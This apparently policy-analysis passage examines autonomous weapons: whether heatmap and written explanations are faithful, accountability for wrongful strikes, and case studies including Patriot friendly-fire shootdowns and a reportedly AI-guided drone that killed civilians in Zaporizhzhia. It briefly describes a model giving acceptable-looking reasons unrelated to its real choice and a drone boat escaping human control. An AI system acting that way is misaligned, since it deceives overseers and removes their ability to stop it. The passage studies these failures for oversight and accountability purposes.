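Many highlighting methods calculate how much each part of an image affects the score, then show the result as a heatmap. A program can estimate the influence of features by changing the input many times and recording how the output changes. Puscas describes a popular tool of this kind, LIME, and warns that it is sometimes unreliable. A rule trace can be exact for rule-based software such as Arkin's ethical governor, but for a neural network it covers only the checks that come after the score. A written reason is also output from a model, so it needs testing like any other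 output.

Engineers can also use a simpler model whose calculations people can follow without a separate explanation, but Puscas reports that such models are far less powerful. Separate methods can explain a complex model without changing its accuracy, but they may describe it wrongly.

### Whether the explanations are faithful

A faithful explanation reports what caused the output, not just a plausible reason for it. Researchers can test a heatmap by erasing the image bit by bit, starting with the regions the heatmap marks as most important. If the heatmap is faithful, the model's confidence should drop faster than when they erase regions at random.

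In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven heatmap methods on a model that classified breast scans. They erased regions of each scan in the order the heatmap ranked them, most important first, and measured roughly the model's average confidence along the way, so lower is better. When they removed regions from the model's calculations altogether, the two best methods each scored 0.336, against 0.512 for a random order. When they painted the regions black instead, the best method scored 0.346 and the random order 0.355. The same heatmaps now looked almost useless, probably because black patches are so unlike normal scans that they lower the model's confidence wherever they fall.

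Most of the methods that explained a particular diagnosis highlighted the tumour in malignant cases, but their scores differed substantially. A sensible-looking heatmap therefore did not guarantee a good score. The model was right only 57% of the time, and the ranking of the methods may not apply to military images. Still, a supplier could easily make an explanation look good by choosing a convenient test, so a reviewer should ask for results from several tests.

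Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, cites a failure in which two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog were remarkably similar, although one was supposed to explain the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute". *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) tested leading methods that use broader concepts instead of pixels on three tasks and found them unfaithful.

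Testers can check a written reason in much the same way. If a model writes that it saw a gun barrel, they can edit out the supposed barrel and see whether the score falls. Without many such checks, it would be unwise to adopt a rule that lets a weapon attack only when its own explanation meets certain criteria, because a model could meet them by giving acceptable reasons that had nothing to do with its choice of target.

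### Whether they help people catch errors

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises several studies which found that explanations often make people agree with a machine more, whether or not it is right. This can raise overall accuracy and still make a weapon more dangerous. Suppose a drone proposes 100 attacks, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong. Without explanations, an operator approves 75 of the right ones and four of the wrong ones, making 81 correct decisions (75 approvals and six rejections). With explanations, the operator approves 85 of the right ones and six of the wrong ones, making 89 correct decisions but allowing two more wrong attacks.

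Experiments with people have produced little evidence that heatmaps and similar highlighting improve performance. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and colleagues with non-experts. Similar examples were the only explanations that improved performance in either experiment, and in one of them people given highlighted features did worse than the control group. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports a small study of experts in which accuracy was 81.7% with heatmaps and 75% without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

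The largest of these experiments involved 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when a deliberately biased AI gave them advice with explanations, and that the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The drop combines the effects of the bad advice and the explanations, so it does not show that the explanations reduced accuracy further. However, the explanations failed to warn clinicians that the AI was wrong, which is the most important purpose of an explanation for a weapon.

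Written explanations have done better in some tasks. In one of the three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), an explanation made people more confident but no more accurate. In another, which used questions from an American law school admission test, written explanations did best both at getting people to accept right answers and at helping them overrule wrong ones. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that in fact-checking, explanations quoting the relevant evidence did not make people rely more on wrong advice, although selective quotation could still mislead them. However, people were only modestly able to tell good explanations from bad. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), another report on AI-assisted fact-checking, participants said they had used the explanations 55.5% of the time when the AI was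 right and 48.1% when it was wrong.

None of these experiments tested people supervising weapons, but they suggest that an explanation is more useful if a person can check it against something, such as a sentence in a document or a part of the picture. An operator told "gun barrel, upper left" would know where to look, unlike one told only "91% armoured vehicle".

### What testers gain

The best argument for explanations is that they help testers discover when a model is using the wrong cue. Some models score 98% or more on MSTAR, the public set of radar images. Researchers made heatmaps for a network with 97.6% accuracy on these images and found that it relied on the background for six of the ten types of vehicle. Later work that scored features by their influence, such as *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), also found that models relied on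 the background.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle in every radar image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and trained a network on what remained. The network named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A second network, pre-trained on radar images, reached 79.2%. Both scored 99.1% on complete images, so the ordinary test did not show that the second network could get more from the background.

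A network that relies on the wrong cue can fail when the scenery changes. Using a newer set of civilian vehicles, Shaya trained a network in simple scenes and tested it in cluttered ones. It was right 22.8% of the time with complete pictures and 30.8% when it was trained and tested on the vehicle alone. Removing the background helped, but the remaining errors show that it was not the only problem. Heatmaps can suggest what to look for, but testers need an experiment like Shaya's to confirm it, and they have time to run one.

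### Wood's doubts about combat

Wood accepts that explanations help designers and troubleshooters but doubts that they help much in battle. He says they have "zero value" while a weapon is operating on an unsupervised mission, because nobody is there to read them. Commanders can't usefully read them beforehand either, because they don't know what the weapon will encounter, so a list of possible explanations would be either too long to use or incomplete.

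For supervised weapons, he warns that a short explanation may leave out the factor that misled the machine, while a long one may overload an operator who has seconds to decide. Puscas raises a related problem with showing probabilities, since an operator who reads that something is 87% likely to be a legitimate target still has to decide whether 87% is enough and what the other 13% might mean.

Wood also worries that explainability will become a "check box". An army might assume that anyone can safely operate an explainable weapon, and so train people less. He would prefer dedicated handlers who know a particular system well, as soldiers know a combat dog. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, but a stranger would struggle to do so even with a written description of each. He adds that poor teamwork between people and machines, not an inexplicable computer, led the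 *Vincennes* to shoot down the Iranian airliner.

His argument about unsupervised missions is sound. For supervised missions, the heatmap experiments support his caution, but the results with checkable written evidence suggest that some explanations could help if the operator has time. The comparison with dogs also has a weakness, because a dog's behaviour does not change overnight, whereas a software update can change a drone's mistakes without changing its appearance or controls. Handlers would need to practise with each new version, and if a munition flies only once, they would have to learn how it behaves mostly from others of the same type.

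Operators may therefore benefit more from knowing when the weapon tends to fail than from a reason for each target. Before the mission, an operator can read a short warning that this version often confuses raised loader arms with gun barrels. Testers have to find the problem before they can write the warning, so explanations that help them find it, such as heatmaps, can also help operators who never see them.

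### What the enemy could learn

A weapon that is easy to understand may be easy to deceive. If an enemy learns that a detector relies on a tank's exhaust, it can hide the exhaust or fit hot pipes to decoys. Developers have to look for such weaknesses to have a chance of fixing them first. Some people argue that developers should avoid producing detailed explanations at all, because documents leak, but an enemy can also find weaknesses by experimenting with captured drones.

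The risk of an explanation depends on who receives it. Testers can work in a secure laboratory, where the benefit is large and the risk is small. An enemy can more easily capture a combat display, so it should probably give the operator the picture and a brief warning but not a full account of the model. An investigator's public report could reveal a weakness that the army has not fixed. The army may have good reason to delay publishing that detail, but not to withhold the time of the attack, the order, or who and how many were killed.

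*'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, a paper from the campaign group Article 36, argues for a legal duty to make weapons' workings intelligible. Such a duty would rule out some systems and give weapons reviewers and courts a basis for examining the rest. But if suppliers could satisfy it with attractive heatmaps, it could become the check box that Wood fears. A duty to keep records and test whether explanations reflect how the system actually works would be harder to satisfy that way.

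### An attack on a tractor

Suppose the drone in the valley sends each target to an operator, who has eight seconds to veto the attack. At 15:12 it destroys the tractor, killing two farmers. It then returns to base with a complete log.

| Question | Record that answers it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the drone, and for what? | The order | The commander, to attack armour until dusk |
| Was the tractor inside the limits of area and time? | Position log, boundary and clock | Yes |
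| What was in front of the camera? | Stored images | A tractor with its loader arm raised |
| What did the detector report? | Detections and scores | Armoured vehicle, 0.91 |
| Who decided that 0.91 was enough? | History of the threshold | Staff lowered it from 0.95 to 0.85 that morning |
| Which model was running? | Version record | An update installed two days earlier |
| Had anyone tested it on tractors? | Test reports | Only the previous version |
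| What did the operator see and do? | Screen recording | A box marked 91% for eight seconds, and no veto |
| Why did the tractor score 0.91? | **No record** | Replays can test possible reasons |
| Why did the operator not veto? | **No record** | The operator's account may help |
| Did the commander understand the risk? | **No record** | A signed briefing would prove only that she received it |

The investigators can establish a lot without explaining the score. The drone would not have attacked at the old threshold of 0.95, so lowering the threshold was one cause of the deaths. The investigators can also look into the missing test, since testers might have found the error if they had tried the new version on tractors.

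To investigate the score, engineers can load the same version of the model and show it the stored image. If it gives 0.91 again, they probably have the right files. They then edit out the loader arm, and the score falls to 0.62. Because any edit might disturb the model, they also cover a patch of grass of the same size, and the score falls only to 0.89, so the arm probably mattered. If they find hundreds of gun barrels in the training images but no raised loader arms, a reasonable explanation, supported by the test, is that the model mistook the arm for a barrel because it had not been trained on such arms. They still cannot be certain that the model learned the mistake in that way.

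If the weapon had been a one-way munition with no radio link, the investigators would have had only the order, the limits, the software version and the test reports. Without the image or the detector's score, they might not have been able to tell whether the detector mistook the tractor for a tank, or recognised a real tank nearby and the munition missed it.

### Who answers for it

In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) uses "accountability gap" to mean the difficulty of holding anyone criminally responsible for a war crime when people had little or no control over a weapon's choice of target. War crimes in the conduct of attacks generally require intent, and nobody in the valley intended to kill the farmers. Bo is replying to Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor who points out that a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle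 for a tank is not a criminal either. Heller thinks the gap is a reason to object to autonomous weapons only if the weapons make it larger.

Bo agrees that the gap already exists, but not that it is inevitable. She argues that comparing human errors with machine errors is misleading because most errors will involve both humans and machines. In the valley, a supplier changed the model, testers did not repeat a test, staff lowered the threshold and an operator let the attack proceed, so each of them could blame somebody else.

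Bo identifies three difficulties for a criminal court. It may be unclear whose act the attack was. It is hard to prove what someone intended or knew, so she expects courts to look increasingly at whether people took a known risk or failed to supervise. It may be impossible to show what caused the strike if nobody can explain the model. When she wrote, no one had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous or other AI-enabled targeting system.

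Records help with all three. The order identifies who launched the drone, and the history of the threshold identifies who accepted more false alarms. A test report may prove that these people knew of the danger. Proving causation may also depend less on explaining the model than Bo fears. If tests showed that the drone attacks one tractor in 20, an attack on a tractor was foreseeable even if no engineer could explain why it happens.

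People cannot determine from a record alone how much risk is criminal, or how to divide blame among those who each contributed a little. *SecODD* proposes a simple rule for cyber defence, under which the party best placed to prevent or detect a safeguard's failure is responsible for it. For example, the supplier is responsible for an unsafe model and the user for poor logging. This rule would work fairly well for contracts and compensation, but criminal guilt also depends on what a person knew or intended, and several safeguards may have failed at once.

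Blame may also fall unfairly on whoever was closest. Bo cites aviation studies in which responsibility stayed with pilots even as automation took over more of the flying. Puscas warns that a perfectly transparent weapon could have the same effect, because an operator who had seen the explanation would seem to have no excuse. A log showing that an operator let eight seconds pass without a veto looks damning unless investigators also know how many other alerts the operator had to deal with and what the screen left out.

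Blaming armies only for errors they could foresee gives them a reason not to test their weapons. An army that learns from testing that its drone mistakes tractors for military targets can no longer say that it did not know. Unless courts and commanders also treat a failure to test as a fault, people who test thoroughly may be easier to blame than those who do not test at all.

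## What combat use and military trials have shown

Defensive weapons have the longest combat record, and even they have hit friendly forces. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the British destroyer *Exeter* saw smoke from a burning oil well and warned nearby ships that an Iraqi missile was probably coming. As The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace for Incoming Missiles in Intense Desert Storm Video* recounts, the American battleship *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The nearby frigate *Jarrett* had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. According to *The C-RAM in action*, a post on an aviation forum, the gun fired at the chaff and four rounds hit the *Missouri*, injuring nobody. The post is a weak source, and it describes a real missile in the air at the time. But GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, a Defense Department account,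 confirms one friendly-fire incident involving a Phalanx in that war.

In June 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American A-6E attack aircraft during an exercise in the Pacific. The aircraft was towing a practice target 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind it, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that both airmen survived. In both accidents the gun found something to hit without trouble, but its radar readings did not show what it should spare. The accidents don't give an error rate, because the accounts do not include how often ships have fired the gun in automatic mode.

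### The Patriot's record in 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it, so it meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. The 2003 invasion of Iraq produced a nearly complete count of attacks and mistakes, which is rare for such weapons.

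The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot units were defending. The units fired at all nine, definitely stopping eight and probably the ninth. But Hawley (2007), an Army psychologist, reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that American units made 11 engagements in all. The other two, 18% of the total, were attacks on friendly aircraft. They destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

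The Patriot's record looks much better per flight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. Both figures are correct. They differ so much because friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

### How a Patriot shot down the Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's radar showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent a coded radio query, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and got no answer. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the two airmen in the Tornado died instantly.

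The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found eight contributory factors:

| Factor | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just Iraq's, and the descending Tornado matched them |
| Rules of engagement | They did not stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft |
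| Doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |
| A battery on its own | Its communications equipment was still in transit, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbour |
| The battery's query codes | It lacked the codes for a simpler backup query that all coalition aircraft could answer |
| The Tornado's transponder | It had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not display |
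| Flight routes | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |
| Instructions to aircrew | They were misleading about flying without a working transponder |

The inquiry uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working without a full link to headquarters. People made the decision to fire. US Central Command's investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), blamed the transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules. The British list is more useful to a weapons reviewer because its first row describes a fault that was present before the Tornado took off, a target profile too broad for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The inquiry also thought that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited for its flight path to change.

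### How a safeguard became a trigger

Commanders responded to the Tornado's loss by keeping launchers on standby. A Patriot in automatic mode could identify a target but not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The change was meant to give people a chance to check the target again.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. One battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also labelled the track as a missile. A second battery then made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. U.S. missiles shot down the jet, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's finding that the matching reports made all three groups more confident, because they treated each other's errors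 as independent confirmation.

Accounts of the launch differ. Central Command's summary states that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, but does not explain why operators mistook a plane for a faster missile. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. He writes that the officer in charge gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. On this account, the system carried out the order exactly, but with a result the officer did not intend.

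An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Central Command took no disciplinary action. Hawley thought the officer didn't deserve a reprimand, since the crews had done what they were trained to do.

### Known faults and older decisions

The Army had plenty of warning. Hawley's early studies had suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army at first told units not to use it. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft are not a concern. The Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made the Army trust the system more.

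Later tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not include the warnings. The Army's inquiry concluded that the Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on the development process, in which the Army's users and the software contractors were badly disconnected. Both explanations can be true, because the contractors could have improved the classification and the Army could have taught its crews to doubt it.

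The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the friend-or-foe system, which had also performed badly in many exercises. It recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support them. The board was right to ask for all of these together, because human control alone did not save the Tornado. The operators made the decision to fire, but they had poor information and had learned to trust the screen.

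Friendly fire can come from piloted aircraft as well as automated batteries. After three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one piloted Kuwaiti fighter was suspected of shooting them down.

### What final guidance adds in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides use drones that can guide themselves through the last part of an attack. An operator picks a vehicle on the screen, the software locks on to it, and the drone continues even if jamming cuts the radio link. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that until recently neither side used machine vision at scale in attacks for anything else. One of these semi-autonomous drones is the Hornet, an American design that hunts Russian supply convoys. It costs $6,000 and can fly more than 100 kilometres, according to Modern Ghana's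 *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* cites Ukrainian intelligence that the V2U, a Russian drone, can select targets and navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the ground. This navigation doesn't rely on satellite signals, which Ukraine jams effectively.

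Final guidance probably does raise the hit rate, because the drone no longer needs a radio link when it is low and easiest to jam. But no army or independent tester appears to have published a measured comparison of the same drones with and without it. Claims of large gains therefore rely on unverified reports from people who make or use the drones, and the hit rates they report depend heavily on which drones they count. Suppose an army launches 100 drones with final guidance. Forty crash, lose their link or get shot down before an operator can pick a target, and 48 of the other 60 hit. The maker can truthfully advertise a hit rate of 80% by counting only those 60, but the army's hit rate from launch is 48%. A fair comparison would count both kinds of drone from launch, against similar targets and in similar jamming. If the targets differed, the software could look more effective than it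 is, because operators might use it mainly on exposed vehicles that they would have hit anyway.

Even a fair comparison would not show that a machine can choose targets. Suppose operators make 1,000 attacks and pick the wrong object in 50 of them:

| | By hand, 30% hit | With final guidance, 80% hit |
|---|---|---|
| Right objects hit | 285 | 760 |
| Wrong objects hit | 15 | 40 |
| Share of hits on wrong objects | 5% | 5% |

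The software makes a drone more likely to hit the target its operator picked, even when the operator picked the wrong one. The greater accuracy has humanitarian value because the drone is less likely to stray into a house next door, but it does not make the operator's choice any better or worse. A weapon that searches for its own targets would need a separate count of wrong choices, and a supplier cannot substitute the hit rate of a drone that a person aimed.

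### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Kramer (2026) first published the details in *The New York Times* article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, using accounts from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage.

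Operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and stored pictures of the terrain let it follow landmarks on the way. Close to the station, it apparently picked its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks. It hit a wall before reaching them. According to The Insider, it had failed to get round a building beside the station.

The investigators had several reasons to think the drone was autonomous. It was flying in a group of about six, and none was transmitting radio signals. Drones of this kind had cameras but no antennas for an operator to use. They also carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that sells for a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the computer was not encrypted, so they could examine the terrain pictures and the code that listed the types of object the drone would recognise and attack.

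| Statement | What supports it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Such drones carried a Jetson Orin | Reporters photographed the computers in two drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model | Strong |
| Nobody was steering by radio | No antennas and no transmissions, according to Ukrainian investigators | Fairly strong |
| The software looked for propane tanks, among other things | Ukrainian officials' reading of the code | Moderate, because outsiders have not published an analysis of it |
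| The drone had selected a tank on this flight | Its programmed destination and the list of targets | An inference |
| It hit the wall because it could not steer round the building | The crash site and the presumed target | An inference |

Meduza notes that the article did not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. The photographs of the other two drones confirm the hardware but not what happened on this flight. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The evidence makes that likely, and it would be stronger if the investigators released the code and any images the camera saved.

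Whether the drone was "autonomous" is also debatable. If the target was the petrol station, a person chose it and the drone only picked where to hit it, but if the target was a tank, the drone chose it. The second reading fits the definition better because nobody had pointed out a tank to the drone, although the operators had limited its choice to a very small area. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described the weapon to Kramer as a "preprogrammed tool" that had learned to track certain objects in virtual reality.

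Intent is therefore the most important part of the case. Ukrainian air-defence officials say Russia has aimed its trial drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres. A petrol station can become a military objective if an army depends on it, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that an army depended on this one. If it was an ordinary station, the people who programmed the flight chose a civilian target, and better target recognition would not have made the attack lawful. It might have killed more people by guiding the drone to the propane tanks.

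We can learn little about recognition from the strike, because the error described in the accounts was in reaching the target. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the drone mistook something else for a propane tank. A drone can recognise an object correctly and still have no clear path to it. The accounts also mention no check for people nearby, although the software could have had one that failed or that the investigators did not describe.

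The limits only partly worked. The drone went to the right neighbourhood and could explode only once, which capped the damage. But it had no antenna to receive a stop order, so no operator could have called it off even if witnesses or cameras had shown people near the station.

Investigators on the side the drone targeted learned an unusual amount about it because the Russians had left its computer readable. They reported what the drone was looking for and how it navigated. They have not published the order, the name of whoever approved the flight, or the detector's scores, and some of these records may exist only in Russia. A court could use the computer to establish what kind of weapon the drone was, but would need the missing records to prove who sent it and what they knew.

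### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine has also tried drones that select their own targets. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a 10 June 2026 report that Ukrainian forces had sent out ten such drones, which lost or cut their communications link and then found and attacked targets on their own. They reportedly killed Russian soldiers. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer.

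This is weak evidence. Kokhanovskyy may know what happened, but a developer has an interest in drones succeeding, and the published account includes no video, software record or independent inspection. The account also omits how many of the ten drones hit anything and how they told soldiers from other people. If it is accurate, the attack matters a great deal, because the targets included people and nothing in the account shows that the drones could recognise surrender.

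The evidence for tests in Russian-occupied Crimea is better. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, confirmed them to *The New York Times*. According to Digital Trends, the targets were fuel storage sites and military equipment, and Fedorov said that no civilians had died. His on-the-record confirmation is good evidence that the tests took place, but he is a less reliable source on their results because Ukrainian officials cannot easily inspect sites in occupied territory. Fuel tanks are also large and stationary, so hitting them would not show that the same drone could pick out a military lorry on a busy road.

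### Drone boats that stopped, and one that did not

American trials have exposed more basic faults. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a Navy test held off California the previous month to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. A boat made by Saronic stopped unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a boat from its rival BlackSea hit it at speed, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos, and The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the BlackSea boat as apparently continuing on its course.

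The first fault left a boat motionless. This is often the safest way to fail, but here it created an obstacle that the second boat did not avoid. Testing each boat alone in open water could have missed the problem.

An accident a few weeks earlier was more dangerous. DroneXL's *US Navy Drone Boat Program Faces Crashes* (2025) reports that a support boat was towing another BlackSea craft, and Reuters reports that the support boat's captain ended up in the water. Hehir (2026), a campaigner for limits on autonomous weapons, appears to describe the same accident in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. In Hehir's account, a drone boat escaped human control for three minutes and capsized a tug, and the Coast Guard rescued the captain. A boat moving at 20 knots covers almost two kilometres in three minutes.

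These reports bear on whether such machines stay within limits and stop when told to. A weapon that moves when its crew think it is inactive is dangerous even before anyone gives it a target. The reports are not evidence about target selection, because none of them describes a boat attacking anything.

Developers reply, rightly, that trials exist to find faults. A programme that never reported a failure would deserve more suspicion than one that reported several. But the strength of that reply depends on whether the faults are then fixed, so a legislator should ask what caused each one, which software version fixed it, and how many hours the boats have since run in the same conditions without a repeat. The news reports don't show how unreliable the boats are, because they describe a few accidents without giving the number of successful runs.

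### The counts that nobody has published

Of the cases here, the Patriot's 11 engagements come closest to giving a usable error rate, but the sample is very small. If they were a random sample, two mistakes in 11 would be consistent with a true rate of wrong attacks anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Even if all ten drones in the June attack had hit lawful targets, the true rate of wrong attacks could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence.

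Outsiders do not have even these numbers for the self-guiding drones in Ukraine, partly because each side has only some of the information. An army that launches one-way drones knows how many it sent and what it programmed them to look for, but it may never learn what they hit. The people under attack can count the dead and collect the wreckage, but they cannot count the drones that crashed in a field or found nothing to attack. Sometimes even the attacker's own records are inadequate. Hehir reports that when the Pentagon was asked about civilian deaths from reportedly AI-assisted strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

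A reviewer would need to know how many drones were launched to search for their own targets, how many attacked, and what each one hit, including civilians and friendly forces. These figures would have to be broken down by software version and type of terrain, with an estimate of how many civilian objects were in view. Neither Russia nor Ukraine appears to have published how many such drones it launched, how many autonomous attacks they made, or how many of those attacks went wrong.

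## Whether machines make fewer targeting mistakes than people

A machine's error rate means little without a human one to compare it with. A drone that attacks the wrong thing once in 50 attempts is an improvement if the soldiers it replaces do so once in 20, but not if they do so once in 200. Supporters of autonomous weapons expect machines to make fewer mistakes, for much the same reasons as Arkin. They argue that people get tired, frightened and vengeful and tend to see what they expect, while a machine can wait, combine more data and be sacrificed if necessary.

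### Heller's argument

Heller makes a full legal version of the argument in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He thinks critics compare these weapons to an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and reliably does what he has decided to do. Decades of psychological research show that real people fall well short of this, especially in danger. For instance, people tend to adjust their first impressions too little when they learn new facts. Heller concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before machines follow the laws of war better than soldiers do.

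Heller also argues that the machine's task is easier than critics suppose, because much of the law depends on what people wear and do, not on what they are thinking. A civilian who fires at the enemy, marks targets or carries ammunition to the front line loses protection whatever his motives. Some soldiers pretend to surrender and then attack, but Heller doubts that machines would be worse than people at spotting this. If people could reliably spot it, he reasons, the trick would have died out long ago.

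Human Rights Watch describes a harder case in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. It expects a soldier to recognise her fear and their game, while a machine might register only a person running towards it and two armed individuals. Heller replies that the main problem is telling whether the guns are real, and that if nobody could, the best clue would be what the mother is shouting, which software can also understand. His reply is stronger now than in 2023, when he published it, because language models have improved. But the weapon would need a microphone that could pick up her voice over the gunfire.

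Some of Heller's figures are weaker than his reasoning. He cites a program that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, with 94.78% accuracy, about the same as people, and a security product that recognises certain types of gun with nearly 95% certainty. Neither figure comes from a battlefield, and where civilians greatly outnumber fighters, a detector that is right 95% of the time can still flag more civilians than fighters. Evidence that people are biased also doesn't establish how often they attack the wrong target, which is the error rate a machine has to improve on.

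### Bo's reply

Bo accepts that human judgement has limits, but she objects to counting human and machine mistakes as separate kinds and comparing them. People choose and label the data a model learns from, and their assumptions stay in the model. For example, some targeting software treats changing phone numbers regularly as one sign that someone is a fighter.

Machines also influence what people decide. Bo cites a report by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli program that marks people as possible targets. One source said that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. If the bomb kills the wrong man, the program misidentified him and a person approved the strike. Bo calls human mistakes that the rest of the system made inevitable "forced errors".

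She also doubts that anybody has the figures to compare machines with people. An accuracy rate describes the sample it came from and may not hold in the next battle. Statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, partly because of military secrecy, and states have not agreed on what error rate would make a weapon unacceptable.

An army could compare a unit that has the weapon with one that doesn't by counting every wrong attack, even though Bo is right that many mistakes aren't the work of one person or machine. Investigators would still have to work out who was to blame, but a legislator deciding whether to buy the weapon could learn a lot from the totals. The lack of statistics on human error is a good reason to start collecting them.

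### What is known about human error

One of the more thorough attempts to find out how often misidentification harms civilians is Azmat Khan's 2021 report in *The New York Times* on more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of alleged civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The military found that misidentification played a part in only 4% of cases. At the sites the newspaper visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. The sites were not a random sample, but the gap suggests that a military's own records can greatly understate its mistakes.

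Neither percentage measures how often an army misidentifies its targets. Suppose 100 strikes harm civilians and misidentification is a major factor in 17 of them. The misidentification rate would be at least 1.7% if the army made 1,000 strikes in all, but it could be as low as 0.17% if the army made 10,000. Comparing either percentage with a detector's false-alarm rate would require knowing how many strikes harmed no one and how many civilians the crews correctly left alone.

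Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied more than 1,000 incidents in which civilians died, found two general kinds of mistake. Soldiers either took civilians for fighters or missed signs that civilians were present. Software that watches for overlooked civilians could reduce the second kind without choosing any targets.

The most famous case of misidentification is Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Crew members reported that an Iranian fighter was descending towards the ship. The captain had less than four minutes to decide and ordered two missiles fired, which killed all 290 people on the airliner.

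According to the Navy's inquiry, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. The crew expected an attack and interpreted the data to fit that expectation. This is good evidence for Heller, because a program that acted only on the recorded altitude and code would have had a more accurate picture than the captain did.

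It also supports Bo's argument. The ship's large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display during the battle. The inquiry recommended changing the displays. Removing the crew might not have saved the passengers either, because an automatic system would have relied on its own target profile, which could have been as flawed as the Patriot's was in 2003.

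### The wrong people on a ridge in Khost

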